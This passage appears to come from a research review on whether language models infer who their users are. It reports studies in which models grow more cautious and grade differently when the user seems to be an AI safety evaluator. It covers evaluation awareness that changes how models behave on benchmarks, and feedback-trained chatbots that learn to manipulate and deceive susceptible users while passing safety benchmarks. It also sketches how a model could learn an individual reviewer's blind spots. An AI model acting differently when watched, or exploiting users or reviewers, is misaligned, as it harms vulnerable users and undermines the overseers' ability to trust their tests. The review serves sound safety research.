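*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used both controls. Its system turns each person's survey answers into a profile of 32 numbers, and a second network turns that profile into the person's own steering vector for the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.

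They tested it on three datasets. The World Values Survey part covers 848 people in the US and UK, with about 130 answers from each person as evidence and 73,288 other answers in total to predict. PrimeX has 858 Americans, whose answers to 18 questions about the nature of the world were used to predict their opinions on subjects such as medicine and risk. The third dataset consists of simulated users who choose food according to two tastes. The table gives the percentage of answers predicted correctly. For the two real surveys, the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer is calculated from the share of answers in which a person disagreed with the majority.

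| Dataset | Commonest answer | Llama, person's own profile | Llama, average profile | Llama, another person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 73 | 64.9 | 63.3 | 62.6 |
| PrimeX | 62 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 58.0 |
| Simulated food choices | about 50 | 61.4 | 50.4 | 49.4 |

A real person's own profile predicted their answers better than the average profile did, by 1.6 points in one survey and 2.4 in the other. Both gains are statistically reliable, so the profiles contain some information about the individual. For simulated users, the gain was 11 points. These users have no other traits, and their choices are partly random, so even a predictor that knew their exact tastes would be right only 66% of the time.

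The gain over another person's profile is larger, at 2.3 and 5.3 points, and Xu and colleagues treat it as the more specific measure. But the average profile is the safer comparison here, because another person's profile can mislead the model. On PrimeX, another person's profile did 2.9 points worse than the average one, so more than half of the 5.3-point gain comes from the harm done by the wrong profile rather than help from the right one.

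On the World Values Survey, the steered model did worse than always giving the most common answer. Neither control shows this, because both compare Llama with Llama, and Llama is a less accurate guide to what most people in these two countries say than a simple table of their answers. A study that reported only the gain from personalization would miss this shortfall.

The survey answers contain more information about individuals than Llama used. Before steering Llama, Xu and colleagues tested the much smaller model that produces the profiles. On the World Values Survey, it correctly predicted 78.9% of answers from a person's own profile, 72.7% from a neutral profile and 70.2% from someone else's. The 6.2-point gain over the neutral profile is less than a quarter of the 27.3 points needed for perfect prediction. On the questions where people disagreed most, the gain was 12.3 points.

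Much of that gain comes from a few broad values. When the system chose which questions to ask, eight out of 131 gave it, on average, about 94% of the gain from a complete history. The profiles steered Llama mainly along a dimension of religious traditionalism, and the steered model's placement of new respondents on that dimension had a correlation of 0.73 with their own answers. That is much higher than the 0.2 for digital twins, but it compares positions averaged over many answers, and single answers are harder to predict.

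A person's place on a scale of religious traditionalism is more specific than their age or nationality, but many people share it, and it can be partly guessed from their age and country. The average profile represents everyone in the survey, so some of the gain over it may come from information that demographics would also supply. VISTA is therefore not a full test for an individuated model.

The steered model also did badly where a person disagreed with the majority, getting only 24.4% of those answers right on PrimeX. This was 11.2 points better than with the average profile, but steering made it 3.7 points worse on answers where the person agreed with the majority.

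### Known authors and strangers

When a model recognises an author, it can use what it learned about them in training, which for a well-known researcher may include their opinions, employer and past disputes. It can do this from the first message, even though the person has mentioned none of these things. But this information reflects the person's public writing, and may be out of date or concern a different side of their life.

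Recognition gives a model almost nothing about people who have published little. In Desai and colleagues' data, Fable 5.2 named only 26% of the 860 Reddit users even once, although they had all posted in public.

The two-hour interviews are the best evidence that a model can infer things about a stranger from a conversation. But the interviewer's job was to get people to talk about their lives, and few people do that when they ask a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet. Zhang and colleagues, who found that Llama often drew unsupported conclusions from real chats, also gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a list of facts about a user and a new request, and asked which facts should affect the reply. The models picked 20% to 40% more facts than human annotators did. In 54.6% of cases, people judged the personalised replies no better than generic ones, while language models acting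 as judges gave them inflated scores.

Llama made a similar mistake when Xu and colleagues gave it 18 of a person's beliefs about the world as text and asked it to write that person's opinion on another subject. It recited the beliefs in 77.6% of its answers and sometimes argued for the opposite side. One user thought that modern medical treatments often create as many problems as they solve, but Llama wrote that this person saw the world as a pretty safe place and that modern medicine was a testament to human innovation.

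## How models behave toward people who test and judge them

A model that recognises someone can treat that person differently, which would matter most if the person's job were to test it. Zhong and colleagues studied this in work published by the research group Transluce in August 2026. They use the term *user awareness* for a model's capacity to work out who it is dealing with and to use that information. In their experiments, the researchers supplied the user's identity, so the models did not have to recognise anyone's prose, and checked whether it changed answers to questions unrelated to the user.

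### Four groups of users

The researchers listed 280 users in four groups of 70. The *famous AI people* are real, and include company founders, professors and 23 researchers who work on AI safety or alignment. The *unknown AI people* are invented, and each has an ordinary name and the same employer as one of the famous AI people. The *famous people outside AI* are real people such as actors, footballers and singers. The *general population* consists of invented Americans with ordinary jobs.

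The same name can appear in two groups. Kyle Joffrion is a student in the general population group, but among the unknown AI people he works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, founded that institute. If a model treats the two Kyles differently, the employer is the reason. If it treats Yudkowsky differently from the Kyle who works at the institute, the reason must be Yudkowsky's name and what the model associates with it.

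Claude could see the user's identity in three places in Claude Code: the e-mail address of the user's account, a working folder named after the user, and a memory file with the user's name and their employer or job. The researchers made up an e-mail address from each person's name, using the employer's domain for people in the two AI groups who had an employer and Gmail for everyone else. For 59 of the famous AI people, they also ran the tests with an address that the person had made public. In another version, Claude saw only the e-mail address.

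When users asked, "What do you know about me?", Claude Sonnet 4.6 named specific achievements for 61% to 71% of the famous users whose name and background it had been given. It sometimes hedged, as in "if you happen to be the Nico Rosberg". So it could connect most of the famous names to something it had learned in training.

Zhong and colleagues stress that the names are only test inputs. The results show how a model responds to a string of text and imply nothing about the conduct, views or trustworthiness of the people named. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sought special treatment and think the effects are almost certainly an accident of training.

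### Four tasks

In the first task, Claude read a dilemma, committed to an action and then estimated how likely it would be to act that way if the situation were real. In one dilemma, Claude is distributing a fixed number of food-bank vouchers to enrolled families when a starving person who is not on the list asks for one. In the second task, without attempting an answer, it estimated its chance of solving a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions.

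The third task was to grade an exchange between a user and an assistant from 1 to 10. In one version, the request quoted the exchange and attributed the assistant's reply to Claude. In another, the exchange came earlier in the same conversation, so Claude seemed to be grading its own work. The fourth task consisted of borderline requests, which sound risky but often have harmless answers.

Every identity got the same 100 or so items in each task, and Claude answered each item once per identity. The measure is a simple difference:

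shift = average for this identity − average for the general population on the same items

A shift of zero means Claude treated the identity like an ordinary user. Sonnet 4.6 did the grading, and Sonnet 5 did the other tasks.

When talking to famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said. It put its chance of solving a hard question 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. It reasoned before stating its confidence 4 points more often. The invented people with the same employers caused smaller shifts in the same direction. On average, Claude refused borderline requests from famous AI people about as often as it refused anyone else's, but it was more helpful or more suspicious toward some of them and less toward others.

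These averages are too small to notice in an ordinary conversation, but a few people produced much larger shifts. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence in its own behaviour fell by 5.0 points, and the share of trials in which it reasoned rose by 25 points. The researchers ranked all 280 identities by the size of their shifts, averaged over five measures. Askell ranked first and Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, second. Only 23 of the 280 identities were safety researchers, but they filled the top five places and eight of the top ten. A random ranking would put about one of them in the top ten.

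Claude's less confident answer to Askell could be more accurate than the one it gave everyone else, but nobody measured how often Claude would act as it predicted. The shift in grades is easier to fault, because the quality of a reply does not depend on who asks for the grade.

The researchers also tried 20 alternatives to the question about confidence, such as how likely Claude was to reverse its answer under pushback, or how strongly it would prefer to leave the decision to a human. Counting the original, the shift was significant for 15 of the 21 questions, and Claude generally became more hesitant and self-questioning.

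The grading gap narrowed but did not close when the prompt attributed the reply to GPT or to "an AI model", or told Claude to be objective. So Claude's modesty about its own work may explain some of the gap, but not all of it. The gap did close with a published set of detailed marking instructions called Prometheus, and with three of the four sets that the researchers had other models write, but not with the longest of the four.

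All these figures come from tasks that the researchers selected because they had already shown an effect. The researchers dropped several tasks that showed no effect in a small pilot, including one in which Claude judged whether transcripts contained *reward hacking* (cheating to get a high score). Most of the dropped tasks had fairly objective answers that Claude nearly always got right. The researchers also chose the Sonnet models because these had some of the largest effects in the pilot. The shifts are therefore probably larger than they would be for a random task and model.

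### Other models, and what they leave unsaid

The researchers then tested 24 models from six families: Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT, Gemini Flash, GLM and DeepSeek. A plain system prompt stated that the user was Askell, one of two invented people at Anthropic, or one of two invented people with Gmail addresses. Each task had 200 items. When the user was Askell, 22 of the 24 models were less confident about their own behaviour than they were with the Gmail users. Compared with the marks they gave for the Gmail users, 21 models gave lower marks to the quoted exchange when the user was Askell, and 22 gave lower marks to the exchange presented as their own earlier work.

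Many of these differences were small. After correction for the number of models tested, the drop in confidence was significant for 16 models, and the two drops in grades were significant for 13 and 12 models. No model shifted significantly in the other direction. Shifts were not consistently larger or smaller in newer models. Many models also shifted for the invented Anthropic employees, but less strongly and consistently.

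Most newer models did mention the user less often in their reasoning. In the runs with Askell, GLM-4.6 referred to who the user was in 64% of its reasoning traces, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%. The rate also fell for the GLM and DeepSeek models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the exception among recent models, at 63%. References to being tested also fell, from 31% for GLM-4.6 and 7.7% for Opus 4.5 to under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models.

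Part of the decline may be an artefact, because some companies show outsiders only a summary of a model's reasoning, and a summary can omit a passing remark about the user. The decline in GLM and DeepSeek is harder to explain this way because they are open models. Anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check whether it treats an evaluator differently would miss most of these shifts.

A model can also respond to a test without mentioning it. Anthropic inspects its models' internal activations during safety audits, and a second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the audited model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means the signs were linked to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, notes that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for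 Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic's report for unclear wording and for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), another LessWrong contributor, gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them into an obvious shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. peralice chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling in earlier work.

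Neither post is evidence that models distinguish between testers, because a line about a benchmark indicates only that a test is under way, not who is running it.

### A particular person, or a kind of person?

Zhong and colleagues' results could mean that Claude has a model of Amanda Askell as an individual, one that predicts more about her than her group memberships do. They could also mean that Claude has learned to be more careful with people who look like AI safety researchers, and that her name is strong evidence that she is one.

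The differences between people are certainly not just noise. Claude answered each item only once per identity, so two identities that it treated identically would still get slightly different averages. For confidence in its own behaviour, the researchers estimated that this random variation had a standard deviation of 0.45 points. They subtracted it and found a lasting spread of 0.44 points among ordinary users and 1.54 among famous AI people. The total spread among ordinary users follows from the two parts:

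total spread = √(0.45² + 0.44²) ≈ 0.63 points

Askell's shift of 5.0 points is nearly eight times that, which rules out chance. But differences between users can last without Claude knowing about the individuals. Some last among the ordinary users, who are invented, so Claude can know only their names and jobs. Famous AI people also differ in employer, field and seniority, any of which could change the answers.

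The unknown AI people, who control for the effect of the employer, caused smaller shifts in confidence than the famous people they were paired with. Fame doesn't explain the difference, because actors and athletes caused almost no shift. The recognised names of AI people must therefore have an effect beyond that of the employer. That effect could still come from a category Claude infers from the name, such as "well-known safety researcher".

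To test the effect of a user's category alone, the researchers took 32 of the invented people at leading AI companies and changed only their job descriptions. Some worked on the systems that run the models, some built tests of the models' abilities, and some tested Claude for misaligned behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points Claude's confidence in its own behaviour shifted for the users who tested for misalignment, for famous people in AI, and for Askell. The researchers also repeated the test with Claude's reasoning switched off.

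| User | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people outside AI | near zero | +0.24 |
| Famous AI people (average) | −1.34 | −1.07 |
| Invented people who test Claude for misalignment | −3.82 | −1.70 |
| Amanda Askell | −5.49 | −5.02 |

(The figures for famous AI people and Askell are for the e-mail addresses that the researchers constructed. With Askell's published address, the shifts were −4.53 and −4.84.)

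An invented name with an evaluator's job lowered Claude's confidence almost three times as much as the average famous AI person did. This isn't surprising, since most famous AI people are not evaluators, but it shows that Claude's confidence can shift a lot without a name it recognises. When the job was stated, Claude's reasoning mentioned the test or the user far more often, and for some of the invented people it discussed being evaluated in 48% of its answers. When Claude answered without reasoning, the stated job kept only 45% of its effect, whereas the famous names kept 80% to 83% of theirs. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the two effects don't have entirely the same mechanism.

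The best evidence for an effect specific to the individual is that, without reasoning, Askell's shift was about three times that of an invented colleague who tests Claude. This comparison isn't quite fair to the category explanation, because her job is different and probably more relevant to questions about how Claude would behave. A fairer control would describe an invented person as someone who "leads the training of Claude's character". If that person caused the same five-point shift, Askell's name would add nothing beyond her job.

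The researchers also ran all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They again found lower confidence and lower grades toward famous AI people, and safety identities took eight of the top ten places. But the individuals ranked differently. Yudkowsky had by far the largest shifts, averaging 3.41 standard deviations over four measures, and Askell ranked 45th. "Angel Diaz", an invented name with an address at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came second at 2.40 standard deviations.

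An ordinary user would average about 0.8 by chance, so 2.40 is probably not noise. GLM-5.2 can't have known anything about a person who doesn't exist, so a name and an employer were enough to produce a larger shift than almost any real researcher did. The same invented person ranked only 37th on Claude.

The different order is weaker evidence against models of individual people than it first appears. Two models could both have detailed knowledge of the same researcher and react to it differently. Askell works on Claude, so there is more reason for Claude to respond to her than for GLM-5.2 to. GLM-5.2 also got the identities through a plain system prompt instead of Claude Code, so the two tests differed in more than the model.

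Claude mostly shifted all its answers in the same direction, whereas a model of an individual should affect some answers more than others, depending on what that person cares about. The researchers compared how the famous AI people and the general population ranked the items, and found reliable differences for 13 of 100 dilemmas, 4 of 99 exam questions and 28 of 100 quoted exchanges. This analysis treats the famous people as one group, so it could miss a reordering specific to one person. The results still fit a general increase in caution better than an adjustment to each person's interests.

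By definition, an individuated model must also predict something about the person, and none of the four tasks requires a prediction about the user. One could test whether Claude can say which kinds of mistake a named evaluator tends to catch, and whether its answers get worse when the prompt names a different evaluator. Xu and colleagues used this type of control when they swapped people's profiles. Without it, a five-point shift toward a name shows that the name affects the answer, but not what Claude associates with the name.

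Each user's name or e-mail address was in the text before the first question, so Claude didn't infer any of these identities from the conversation. The e-mail addresses also contained the users' names. When the text included only the e-mail address, GLM-5.2's shifts in confidence toward famous AI people were about half as large, at −0.81 and −0.65 points instead of −1.39 and −1.64. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that some models could recognise a well-known evaluator from their prose instead of an e-mail address, but neither study tested whether recognition from prose also changes behaviour.

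Zhong and colleagues mention a model whose behaviour clearly depended on one person's opinions. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This also differs from modelling an evaluator, because Musk was not the user and Grok looked up his views instead of predicting them.

### Learning which users to exploit

The identities in the Transluce study changed answers as a side effect of training. An earlier experiment shows how training could instead reward a model for picking out certain users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on the reactions of users instead of paid raters. Companies have an interest in doing this because users give thumbs up and thumbs down for free.

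The users were simulated. In the main targeting experiment, a chatbot therapist talked to users with problems such as smoking, gambling or overspending. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the users' backgrounds and opening messages. The chatbot was a copy of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and another copy rated each of its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the highest-rated sixteenth and fewer like the lowest-rated sixteenth, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

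*Susceptible* users (the researchers call them "gameable") rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their harmful habit, and the other users did not. Before replying, the chatbot received notes about the user. In these notes, susceptible users came across as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who make their own decisions. The notes never specified how a user would rate anything.

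Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. In one illustration, two invented users differed only in their character traits, and the same trained model answered them differently. In another test, where the model reasoned in writing before it replied, it usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

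A model like this passes ordinary tests. Training with 2% susceptible users did not change the model's scores on standard benchmarks for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, presumably because nothing in the benchmarks resembled a susceptible user. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

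### Which cues the model used

Describing a user as gullible comes close to telling the model whom to exploit, so Williams and colleagues changed the cues in four further experiments. Half of the users in these experiments were susceptible.

| What distinguished the two kinds of user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the notes, red or blue | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the gullible traits |
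| Clear differences in the opening message, no notes | Harmful behaviour, faster than with the gullible traits |
| Subtle differences in the opening message, no notes | Little ability to tell users apart in one exchange, but no trouble with two |
| Nothing at the start, only replies during the conversation | Harmful in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% with others |

The colour experiment shows that this takes little understanding of people. Liking red doesn't make anyone easier to manipulate, and the chatbot learned the link only because training rewarded it. It learned faster from this cue than from a description of the user as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first because of its earlier safety training, whereas a liking for red would not.

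In the last experiment, both kinds of user began identically, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by how they responded. It did so imperfectly. About 79% of the harmful conversations were with susceptible users, and the rest were with people who disliked the behaviour.

Those errors would matter more if susceptible users were rare. Let *q* be the probability that the user is susceptible, given everything the chatbot has read. Encouraging a harmful habit gains *G* rating points from a susceptible user and loses *L* points from anyone else. On average, it pays if:

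*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *L*

If *G* and *L* are equal, *q* must be above 50%. When half of all users are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 1, so any evidence that the user is susceptible is enough. When 2% are susceptible, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the cues need a combined likelihood ratio above 49. The notes could provide a ratio that high, because only susceptible users had such traits.

The replies alone probably could not. In the experiment with identical openings, harmful conversations were 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 times as common with susceptible users as with others. If those rates stayed the same with 2% susceptible users, only 7% of the harmful conversations would be with the people who reward them:

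3.75 / (3.75 + 49) ≈ 0.07

The ratings would then push the chatbot to wait for stronger evidence or to stop. Williams and colleagues also expect the rates to change with the share of susceptible users, though they did not run this experiment at 2%.

The same calculation applies to a model that tries to spot evaluators among its users. Very few users are evaluators, so a vague sign of expertise would produce mostly false alarms. A recognised name or the e-mail domain of a testing organisation would be much stronger evidence.

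The chatbot learned to target users by type, sorting them into two kinds. It never saw the same opening twice in training, so it can't have learned anything about a particular individual. The simulated users are also much cruder than people, and a small model from 2024 played both the chatbot and most of the users. The researchers never tested real users, partly for ethical reasons. Their result shows that user feedback can create this behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour arises in commercial models or that any developer's training has produced it.

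### Reviewers the model can't name

The people who judge models during training are usually paid annotators, who compare or rate finished answers. Williams and colleagues think annotators are harder to exploit than users, because the model generally has no information about who will rate its answer. Without that information, it can't learn that one annotator checks arithmetic and another doesn't, but it can learn tricks that work on the average annotator, such as making a wrong answer look convincing. A concurrent study they cite found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions.

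They note an exception when annotators chat with the model themselves, as in a 2022 Anthropic project, because their messages can then reveal something about them. Programming assistants that add the user's e-mail address to the text the model reads weaken the protection further. An evaluator who tests a model through such a tool may give it their name and employer without mentioning either.

Models can change their estimate of a user quickly during a conversation. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* (2025) switched users partway through a chat and read the user's likely age group from the model's activations. If the new user announced the change, the estimate switched immediately. Otherwise it usually took one or two turns, and the model detected adolescents fastest. But age is a broad category with many cues in ordinary writing, while a reviewer's blind spot might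 show only in what she fails to comment on.

Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues tested whether a model can infer an unnamed evaluator's standards or blind spots within a conversation. The experiment with identical openings could be adapted to test this. Simulated reviewers would begin in the same way, then comment on several reports in a row, each consistently overlooking one kind of error. Researchers would check whether the model's remaining errors shifted towards the kind its reviewer overlooks.

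The reviewers in the final test would need blind spots that none of the training reviewers had. If every training reviewer skipped either the arithmetic or the sources, the model could succeed by identifying which type it faced, as Llama did with susceptible users. If it then met a reviewer who checks both but never reads the tables, and it began leaving errors in the tables after a few rounds, it would have learned her blind spot from those rounds.
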